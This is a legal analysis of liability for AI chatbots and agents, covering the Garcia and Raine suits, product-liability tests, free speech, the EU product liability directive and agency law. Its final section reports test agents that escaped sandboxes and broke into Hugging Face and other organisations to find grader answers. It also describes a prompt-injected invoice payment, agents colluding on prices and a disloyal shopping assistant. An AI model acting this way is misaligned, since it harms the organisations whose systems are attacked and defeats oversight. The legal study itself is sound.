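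That reasoning has no obvious limit. A chatbot can produce a harmful sentence only if its design allows it, so a lawyer can recast almost any complaint about words as a complaint about a missing filter. One workable limit would be to treat a fault as one of design only if the company could fix it without a court deciding which ideas the chatbot may express. A missing age check is clearly a design fault under that test, but a character's affectionate tone is a less clear case.

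*Garcia* also matters to developers that supply models to other companies. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Judge Conway said that it would not be enough for Character Technologies to have used technology like Google's that was already public. The claim against Google survived because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and supplied computing services tailored to the company's needs. A developer that rents one model to every business on standard terms seems less involved than Google allegedly was, so a claimant would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

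Judge Conway also let Garcia's failure-to-warn claim proceed, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger. The judge allowed the negligence claims too, reasoning that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, on largely undisclosed terms (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Because the case settled, no jury heard the evidence, and the distinction between design and ideas rests on one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

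### *Raine* and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine blame ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, filed in San Francisco, they sue for design defect and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they rely on the consumer-expectations test.

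OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that Adam showed signs of risk for several years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages could help either side, because they suggest both that the safeguards worked and that the software repeatedly detected the danger but the conversations continued anyway.

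On February 3, 2026, an order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated *Raine* with similar suits so that one judge can manage their shared questions. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) puts the total at twelve. Other plaintiffs have sued over medical answers. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a strict liability claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose after ChatGPT allegedly advised him to combine drugs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a woman who died after the chatbot allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the claimant survived but says bad advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

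Lawyers disagree about how much the courts have decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads *Garcia* as confirming that courts are extending to AI systems the approach they took to social media. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies, says that *Garcia* left open whether an AI system is a product and that the court in *Raine* has not resolved duty, defect or causation. Mondaq understates *Garcia*, which did answer the product question for claims about design, but Chambers draws a broad conclusion from one ruling that no appeals court reviewed.

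The social media cases conflict, though less than they appear to. In 2023 a California state judge held that Facebook, as a platform that connects people, was more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether features such as the recommendation algorithm might be products. The same year, a federal judge in California compared particular features with physical goods and let product claims against several platforms proceed.

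In April 2026, OpenAI also failed to win dismissal of a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the company had objected to a related suit in state court. That objection does not address whether ChatGPT is a product.

A more direct test may come from three suits in which families allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In one suit, according to Rinkerman, the plaintiffs support their claim that ChatGPT is a product by citing OpenAI's own description of it as one. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss all three suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses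 factual information. Another federal judge in Florida would not have to follow *Garcia*.

### Is a chatbot's answer a service or protected speech?

Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument, in a father's suit over his son's suicide, that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuited to product liability. The idea is that a conversation generated for one user is more like a consultation than a manufactured good. Older authority also treats information differently from goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating the wrong species. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

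The same court distinguished the mushroom encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which judges had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. Although a wrong dose looks much like a wrong entry about mushrooms, the household assistant resembles the chart when it works out a dose from a child's weight, and the encyclopedia when it discusses whether to worry about a fever.

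The reasons for strict liability also apply better to a chatbot than to a consultant. A chatbot company sells the same software to millions of people, can find a fault by studying many conversations, and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices.

Free speech is a more serious obstacle because a successful First Amendment defence could defeat negligence claims as well as product claims. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently dismissed suits blaming media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also relied on its users' right to receive speech, which doesn't depend on whether a chatbot has rights. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, thinks the First Amendment does protect chatbot output. If so, most claimants would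 have to meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for unlawful incitement to violence.

Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech. The defendants had compared the app with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why a language model's words are expressive in the same way. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned in 2024 whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model determines which posts are hateful.

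FIRE, a free-speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" in its discussion of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* FIRE has a point that readers can have a right to receive a text even if no human chose its words. But Judge Conway left open whether chatbots fall outside the First Amendment.

Claimants in the later cases have also contested the defence. A widow in the Florida State litigation told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In a case about children's social media, a California federal judge said that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The judge's statement helps chatbot claimants only a little, because a feed arranges other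 people's posts while a language model produces sentences.

Even if courts decide that chatbot output is speech, the parent's claim should survive. Patients have long been able to sue doctors over careless advice, though that advice is also speech. A duty to calculate a child's dose correctly doesn't restrict anyone's opinions. The speech defence is stronger for Character.AI's fictional characters, because a court would have to decide what a character may say about love or death.

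### Proving a safer design when the answers vary

Suppose the parent sues in a state that requires her to prove a safer alternative design existed. Her expert has to show that the alternative was feasible at the time and would have reduced the danger without making the product much less useful or creating another danger. For a lawnmower, the expert can build a guard and show that it keeps fingers away from the blade every time. An AI assistant may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so the expert needs statistics to show that the alternative is safer.

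One alternative design is an assistant that asks for the child's weight and passes it to an ordinary calculator. The expert puts the parent's question to the original assistant 2,000 times and gets an adult dose in 20 runs, an error rate of 1%. The redesigned version gives an adult dose once in 2,000 runs, or 0.05%. The transcript already proves that the assistant gave her the wrong dose, so the expert uses the test to assess whether the redesign would have prevented the error.

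If the original error rate is *p* and the redesigned rate is *q*, the redesign prevents a share (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the errors, assuming it creates no new ones. Here the share is 95%. A civil claimant has to show that the redesign would more likely than not have prevented the error that harmed her, so the share must be above half, which means *q* must be less than half of *p*. Some American courts have used similar reasoning about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled a person's risk of disease.

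A small improvement is much harder to prove. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% at the usual standard of statistical significance, the expert would need about 4,700 runs of each version. If the original error rate were 0.01% and the redesign halved it, she would need about 470,000 runs of each. A developer can run that many tests fairly easily, but a family may not be able to. Even if the expert proved that the redesign halved the error rate, the probability that it would have prevented the claimant's harm would be exactly 50%, and the claimant must show more than 50%.

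The expert also has to recreate the conditions of the original conversation, including the parent's exact words, the assistant's memory of earlier chats, and the version of the model in use that night. If the developer has retired that version, nobody can run the test. A lawyer should therefore ask for the model to be preserved as early as she would for a broken ladder.

An assistant that refused every medical question would never give a wrong dose, but some parents would guess instead, and their guesses might be worse. The calculator is a better alternative because it still gives parents a useful answer. The company might reply that the extra questions delay help or that parents type the wrong weight. California's rule that the maker must justify its design helps a claimant who can't inspect the model.

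The consumer-expectations test avoids most of these calculations, since few parents would expect an assistant to recommend an adult dose for a small child. But California confines that test to products whose safety jurors can judge from ordinary experience, and a company could argue that a language model is too complex for that. It could also argue that everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes. If courts accepted this second argument, a product would be less likely to count as defective simply because its faults were well known.

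Finally, the company may blame the parent, who could have read the label on the bottle. In most states, her carelessness would reduce what she could recover for her own losses but would not defeat her claim. The child took no part in the decision and has a separate claim.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

A company could also try to blame the AI system. In tort law, an independent and unforeseeable event can break the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and an injury. A deployer might argue that it gave the system careful instructions and that the system's own unpredictable decision to ignore them was such an event. This argument would sound stronger for more autonomous systems.

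California's AB 316 rules out this argument for the developer, the deployer, and a household that used an agent to do harm. The usual defences remain, so in the prompt-injection case the deployer could still blame the fraudster who sent the false invoice.

The statute doesn't decide whether an assistant is a product or what makes one defective. It may change few results, because no court has recognised a chatbot as a separate wrongdoer, and Air Canada failed with a similar argument in British Columbia. It mainly saves claimants in California the time and money of answering that argument. Congress or a state could settle the product question just as directly. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two US senators introduced in 2025, would define AI systems as products.

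### The EU's revised directive

The EU updated its product liability law to cover software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive that introduced strict liability across Europe but left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive is not specific to AI, and most of its rules apply to toasters as well as chatbots.

Software is now a product whether it runs on the buyer's own device or in the cloud, and the company that develops it is a manufacturer. The household assistant is therefore a product even though the parent only subscribes to it. The developer of the model inside it may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

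The recitals, which explain a directive's purpose, add that information is not a product. That could matter when an AI system gives a wrong dose. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service and was unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object.

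The assistant's software produced the dose, whereas printing a newspaper doesn't produce the advice in it, so deployers will have a weak argument when they compare their assistants with the newspaper. A medical calculator that gives the wrong number is plainly defective software, and a conversational calculator should be no different. But European judges will have to distinguish a product from the ideas in it, much as Judge Conway did.

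A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. People can be entitled to expect more safety than they actually do, so a company can't lower the standard by getting people used to errors. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after it is sold affects its safety. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

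Under the 1985 directive, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. This suited goods that the producer no longer controls once they leave the factory. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can't use that defence for a defect in software, including an update, while the product is still under its control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has control, and it is also responsible for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If the assistant starts giving wrong doses after the developer changes the model, the deployer can't rely on good results from before the change.

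Updates also affect which law applies. The old rules still govern products put on the market before December 9, 2026, but a substantial modification counts as putting a new product on the market. An assistant launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major upgrade. It isn't obvious which updates to a model would count as substantial.

### Evidence and presumptions

American claimants can usually demand a company's internal documents during a lawsuit, but this is far more difficult in much of Europe. The new directive lets a court order disclosure once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The court may also require the company to present evidence, such as very long logs, in a form that people can understand.

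The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the company failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

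The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

In the wrong-dose case, the parent would start with the conversation and the hospital's records. Giving an adult dose in reply to a question about a child looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court could presume the defect without 2,000 test runs. An overdose is also the typical result of wrong dosing advice. The company might rebut the presumption by proving that she never mentioned a child. But a company can disclose only the evidence it has, so the directive helps the parent less if no other law required the company to keep logs.

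### Defects nobody could have discovered

The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what companies in the industry usually do. For software, the period over which that knowledge is judged now lasts as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product, so the manufacturer has to keep up with new research.

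An English case under the old directive suggests that the defence should fail when a developer argues that nobody can predict which question will produce a wrong answer. In 2001 the High Court considered patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test that could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the fault in a particular bag. Language models are known to invent facts sometimes, so a wrong dose is a known kind of defect, even if nobody can predict which answer will contain it. The defence is more likely to succeed for a kind of failure that no researcher has yet described.

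EU states can also remove the defence in some circumstances. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products, and Spain removed it for food and medicines.

Each state has to put the new directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. If a state misses the deadline, a person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but the national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allowed.

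### Why the EU dropped its AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the revised product rules together with a separate AI Liability Directive, which dealt with claims based on fault, such as a claim that a business had used an AI system carelessly. The proposed directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

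The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Industry groups had argued that the proposal would duplicate the AI Act and the revised product rules. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal.

The duplication was only partial. Product liability mainly falls on manufacturers and suppliers, so it doesn't help someone who complains that a business used a sound product carelessly. It also covers fewer kinds of loss than many national fault rules. The proposal would have made fault easier to prove wherever national law already compensated the loss, without creating new kinds of compensation. Those claims now depend on 27 sets of national evidence rules.

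### The 40-dollar loss

The main limit of product liability in both the United States and Europe is that it generally doesn't cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property. The car seat purchase caused this kind of loss. The assistant bought a sound car seat for 40 dollars more than the parent needed to pay, but nobody was hurt and nothing broke.

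Most American states don't allow product liability claims for purely economic loss. Hospital bills and lost wages are recoverable because they follow from an injury, but a customer who only got a bad deal has to rely on contract or consumer law. The EU directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of private data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss is not enough by itself to support a claim. If the assistant deleted the parent's family photographs, she might be able to claim the cost of restoring them under the directive, but not the 40 dollars.

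The exclusion has a sensible basis. Physical injuries are limited by the number of people near the product, while a faulty payment system could cause losses to customers, their creditors and the creditors' own suppliers, with no obvious limit. Businesses can also agree in advance, by contract, who will bear a financial loss.

That reasoning is less convincing for a household agent. The parent didn't negotiate the deployer's terms, and her loss is easy to measure and affects nobody else. Managing money is also much of what such an agent is for. Of the four errands that went wrong, only the dosing question led to an injury, while the lost gym dispute, the 600-dollar payment and the car seat caused only financial losses. If a million customers each overpaid by 40 dollars, they would lose 40 million dollars in total and have no product liability claim in either system.

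A legislature could change this without allowing unlimited claims. For example, it could let consumers recover money that a defective agent directly took or overspent, up to a fixed limit, and continue to exclude indirect losses. The EU could have done this when it added data to the list of protected property, but it left financial loss to contract, consumer and payment law.

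## Which assumptions of existing law do autonomous agents break?

Lawmakers wrote bank, medical and consumer law for products that have a stated purpose and stay the same until their maker changes them. They assumed that someone could measure whether a product worked, that one company would answer for it, and that a person would review important decisions before they took effect. They also assumed that harm would occur case by case, with each firm failing its own customers. An AI agent can break all six assumptions, but some laws depend on them much more than others.

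### Six assumptions compared

In the table, a dash means the law does not rely on the assumption, or agents do not break it. "Repairable" means a regulator or court could solve the problem by interpreting existing rules, "new rule" means interpretation would not be enough, and "unclear" means lawyers could reasonably disagree. The April 2026 bank guidance does not cover agents, so its row shows how well its methods would work if the agencies applied them to agents.

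| Body of law | Fixed purpose | Fixed version | Measurable outcome | One responsible maker | Human who reviews | Harm case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance on models (US) | Repairable | Repairable | New rule | — | Repairable | Repairable |
| Payment rules (US) | — | — | — | — | Unclear | New rule |
| Medical device law (US) | New rule | Repairable | Unclear | New rule | Repairable | Unclear |
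| Consumer law (US and UK) | — | — | — | — | Unclear | Repairable |
| Product liability (US) | — | Repairable | Unclear | Repairable | — | New rule |
| Negligence (US and UK) | — | — | Unclear | — | Repairable | New rule |

Agents cause the most trouble for the laws that are best at preventing harm. Bank guidance and device law have the most entries because they require checks before anyone relies on a system. A reviewer can't approve a system in advance without knowing what it is for, which version people will use and what a good result looks like. Consumer law and negligence require less of that knowledge because they mostly deal with what has already happened, but they usually apply only after someone has lost money or been hurt.

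*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) explains that agents are hard to test partly because ordinary tests compare a fixed output with a known answer, while an agent works out a new series of steps on each run. The paper also points out that a deployer can change what a system can do. A company that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database has built something the model's developer never tested.

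Two laws can also create conflicting incentives for a company. When a supplier releases a safer model, device law gives the company a reason to keep the version it tested until it has checked the new one. But the EU's revised product liability rules make the company liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. It can comply with both only by testing the new model quickly.

Several laws may also depend on a human check that nobody makes. When the household assistant paid the false invoice, the bank could treat the instruction as the parent's own, and the deployer could say that she had chosen to let the assistant pay bills, even though she had done so to avoid having to look at them.

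### Intent when nobody chose the act

A fund's trading agent, told only to maximise profit, may spoof the market even though nobody at the fund intended it. A similar problem arises in competition law. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by four UK regulators, reports experiments in which agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level and kept them there without being told to. All the experiments took place in simulated or controlled conditions.

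Cartel law in Britain and the United States generally requires an agreement between firms, or at least some contact. A shop can legally watch a rival's price and match it. If two shops' agents separately learn that a car seat earns more at $120 than at $100, parents pay what they would pay under a cartel, but a prosecutor may have no agreement to prove.

One answer is to infer an intention from the agent's behaviour. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that courts can attribute intentions to software that has none and apply objective standards to what it does. That seems reasonable for deciding who should pay for a loss. It is much harder to defend in a criminal case, where a manager could go to prison for an intention that only the software appeared to have.

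Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors would put legal duties on the agents themselves. Their proposed "Law-Following AIs", as summarised in The Regulatory Review, would refuse illegal actions even when those actions would help the user. Such a duty could settle whether an agent acted wrongly, but the agent would have no money to pay a fine, so legislators or courts would still have to decide which person or company pays.

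### What a developer has to foresee

Negligence depends on what a careful person could have foreseen and doesn't require intent. Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that companies often say they can't know how their software reached a harmful decision. If courts accepted that as proof that the harm was unforeseeable, companies would face the least negligence liability for their least predictable agents.

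*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines foreseeability in American law through the example of a hospital that lets an agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. If the family sues the developer, foreseeability can matter at three stages.

A judge first decides whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care, and states differ considerably in how they approach this. Oregon's courts in effect presume a duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume one, but strong policy reasons can defeat the presumption. In New York, judges look closely at the facts, so the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed, the case would end before a jury heard it.

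If the case continues, the jury considers whether the developer was careless, given how likely and serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. The jury doesn't need to find that anyone could have predicted the exact accident. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk. Finally, the jury asks whether the death was the general kind of harm that made the conduct risky.

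Abungu would change the questions judges decide but not those juries decide. Courts that now look at the detailed facts would instead treat one category of harm as foreseeable: personal injury caused by an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing something its makers did not want). The result depends heavily on how a court describes the event. For example, anyone could predict that a scheduling agent might delay an urgent operation, but few people could predict that this agent would misjudge this patient because of a quirk in the hospital's records.

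Abungu justifies this change by arguing that unpredictability is partly the developer's choice, drawing on work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues about how engineers define a problem. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Similarly, developers specify the performance they want from a model, but not how it gets there. They could use simpler methods that people can follow, such as decision trees, but these usually perform worse.

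This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to opacity. A decision tree couldn't run a parent's errands, so the real alternative to an opaque household assistant is often no assistant at all. The argument works better for autonomy, because the developer or deployer decides how many steps an agent may take before someone approves them. Abungu also responds well to companies that say everyone in the industry builds agents this way, by noting that courts have long been willing to find a whole industry's custom careless.

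The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to imposing duties without regard to foreseeability, because people can't take precautions against what they can't foresee. Abungu replies that the jury would still consider foreseeability later, so a developer could escape liability for a bizarre accident.

Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that tort law can adapt, and that malfunctions raise no real difficulty about foreseeability but misalignment is a hard case. That case is getting easier, because a developer can hardly say that an agent break-in is unimaginable after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each public failure makes similar ones more foreseeable, although the first victim has no earlier failure to point to.

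Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it could help the child who received an adult dose but not a parent who lost 600 dollars.

### Why pay and supervision work differently on software

People have always relied on others who know more than they do and want different things. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which the principal is the person who delegates a task. Kolt applies it to a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000.

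The user can't tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop well. She may not learn much afterwards either, because honest dealing is harder to measure than profit. A human agent has to tell the principal about important facts that he knows or should know, but researchers are still working out how to establish what a language model "knows".

Her instruction also leaves the agent to decide which website to use, which customers to approach and what to tell them. Under the law, a human agent should interpret vague instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Developers can train software to ask too, but every question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save. An AI agent may also create further agents to help it, whereas a human agent can normally appoint a helper only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

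Disloyalty can have a different cause in software than in people. A dishonest broker cheats clients for his own gain, but there is only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. An agent can still work against its user because of how a company built it, as the household assistant did when it bought the more expensive car seat.

Employers deal with these problems partly through bonuses and the threat of dismissal, but software has no savings to increase or career to protect. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program built to care about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. A bonus also helps only if the agent could do better by trying harder, and an AI agent often fails because it meets an unfamiliar task. Incentives still work on the company that sells the agent, which is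 a good reason to make that company pay for failures.

Kolt doubts that supervision will work well either, since agents may act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. Other AI systems could monitor them, but those systems can fail in the same ways. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, answer that people can monitor software better than they can monitor other people. Both points are partly right, because a company can record every step an agent takes, which no employer can do with a clerk, but someone still has to judge whether the steps were sensible.

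### A thousand firms and one model

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of ten agents will fail each year, and in about 95% of years the number will be between 4 and 16. If all the agents instead run on the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it makes them all fail, the average is still ten failures a year, but no agents fail in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 fail in the other.

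A regulator who examined one firm at a time would see a 1% risk whether failures were independent or came from a shared flaw. Past experience wouldn't help much, because with a shared flaw there is a 90% chance that ten years would pass without a failure (0.99^10). If each failure costs $1 million, a $20 million insurance fund covers all the losses in more than 99% of years when failures are independent. If the shared flaw appears, the firms owe $1 billion, and the fund can pay only 2% of it.

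Spreading the firms across three models would only partly help. If each model had an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would rise to about 3%, but a single flaw would affect only about 333 firms. The present market is close to this arrangement, since nearly all the agents surveyed by the AI Agent Index ran on models from three developers.

These figures describe extremes, because firms connect a model to different tools and set different limits. If half the firms capped payments low enough to make the flaw harmless, 500 would fail instead of 1,000. No one has measured how closely agents' failures match across firms. Some match is to be expected because a company can copy one trained system as often as it likes, as scholars quoted by Kolt point out. An error can also spread from one agent to another, even if they run on different models. One advantage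 of sharing a model is that the developer can correct the flaw for everyone at once.

Negligence and product liability have trouble with a flaw in a model that many firms use, because they deal with one defendant's conduct or product at a time. Each firm could argue that choosing a leading model was sensible. The developer may be liable, but perhaps not for the full amount. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects companies in the AI supply chain to divide liability mainly by contract, and suppliers' contracts often cap what they owe. Bank supervisors are better placed because they can see many firms at once, and they already worry about borrowers defaulting together in a recession.

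### One shop assistant and four regulators

The DRCF sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy:

- a tool does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document;
- an assistant plans a few steps and suggests what to do next, but leaves the action to the user;
- an operator carries out a limited job from start to finish once the user authorises it;
- a collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs approval for decisions with a large impact;
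- an autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

The household assistant is an operator when it pays the bills. In March 2026 the DRCF described the top two levels as mostly theoretical, which already looks dated after the July break-in. Osmond and Jego object to treating autonomy as a scale. They think the important change comes when a developer puts a model in a loop and gives it tools, and they warn that rules written for the highest levels could leave out simpler agents that can already do harm. An older model that can alter a database may need more control than a newer one that can only write text.

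The levels don't change who is responsible. The regulators say that autonomy "does not remove organisational responsibility", so a retailer can't excuse a breach of the law by blaming its agent. The paper is not a statement of policy, but the CMA takes the same position on consumer law in its guidance.

The DRCF then imagines a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and gives refunds. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could ask whether a person was meaningfully involved when the assistant made a significant decision, such as offering credit to a customer. If the assistant recommended store credit or insurance, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules could also apply. The CMA could look into a wrongly refused refund, or prices that the retailer's agents coordinated with a rival's agents. Ofcom, the communications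 regulator, would be involved only if the assistant searched other websites in a way that made it a search service under the Online Safety Act.

So there may be plenty of law, and the customer has to work out which part applies. The retailer needs detailed records to explain what its agent did, but data protection law requires it to use no more personal data than it needs. It can meet both demands if it decides carefully what to record, though a small shop may not have anyone who can do that.

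### The case that existing law can cope

Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to manage software as if it were a person. They use agency law to identify problems to avoid, such as agents exceeding their authority, and look for solutions in engineering. Much of their case relies on application programming interfaces, or APIs, which are fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. An interface can block payments over a set limit, like the 200-dollar refund cap on the bank's disputes agent, whereas a human employee can ignore the limit and may be fired only afterwards.

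They also rely on value alignment, which means training a model to act in line with human values, and want developers to include the duty of loyalty in that training. An agent could also explain its plan before acting, so the user can correct it. In the parent's case, a payment limit would have blocked the 600-dollar transfer, and an explained plan might have revealed the more expensive car seat.

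But many agents operate a web browser as a person would and never use a shop's API, which is roughly how Perplexity's agent came into conflict with Amazon. An interface also can't distinguish a genuine bill for 150 dollars from a false one. Finally, someone has to want the limits, and a deployer that earns commission from retailers has little reason to train its assistant to be loyal to shoppers unless the law requires it.

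The comparison with employers is also a serious argument. A shop can't predict everything its staff will say, but the law has long made employers answer for them. Some businesses take responsibility for their software in the same way, without waiting for a court to require it. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, and whose chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software. For everyday losses of this kind, existing law needs little more than a clear statement that the business is responsible.

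The comparison fails for large numbers of identical agents, because a thousand clerks at different firms won't all misread the same instruction at the same time. It also applies poorly to developers, who don't employ the deployer's agent. An article excerpted by The ALI Adviser argues that negligence is flexible enough to cover developers, and that it could apply to their internal use of a model, poor protection against its theft, or a decision to release it openly. That seems right about the scope of negligence, but whether a claim would succeed depends on what careful developers do, which courts have barely begun to decide.

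### Would better records solve the problem?

A law can fail because its principle is flawed or because evidence or resources are lacking. If it would give a clear and sensible answer with perfect records from every agent and enough staff at every regulator, the rule itself is sound.

On that test, the hidden preference behind the car seat purchase is a problem of resources, because the CMA could already act against it. The rejected gym dispute is mostly a problem of evidence, since the bank could see and correct its agent's mistake. The same goes for a lender that can't reconstruct why its agent refused a loan. Unpredictable accidents belong here too, as long as courts describe the harm broadly enough.

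The 600-dollar payment is different. A perfect record would show the hidden instruction and when the assistant followed it, but it would still be unclear under Regulation E whether the parent had authorised the transfer. In the wrong-dose case, the record would prove what the assistant told her, but it would not make device law apply to the assistant. A complete log of the fund's trades would show a pattern of spoofing but no person who intended it.

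The shared flaw also fails the test. Each of the 1,000 firms could produce flawless records showing that it had tested its agent and accepted a 1% risk, and all of them might have met their legal duties.

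## Which risks of advanced AI does existing law leave uncovered?

Banking, medical device and consumer laws apply once someone uses or sells a model, and people can bring negligence and product liability claims after they have been harmed. But a general-purpose model can be dangerous before any of this happens. Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into computer networks and keeps it for its own research. The model has no customers, no sector regulator oversees its use, and for a while it has harmed no one.

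### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in its case to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The tests included tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers.

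From July 10, the agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained credentials and some private data. Most already had the right answers but had wrongly concluded that the grader would require more. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". An OpenAI team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance.

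The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by Claude models at three organisations, the earliest in April. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, the test machines had internet access even though Claude was told in its instructions that they had none. An older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Meta also blamed Irregular for mistakenly giving one of Meta's models internet access.

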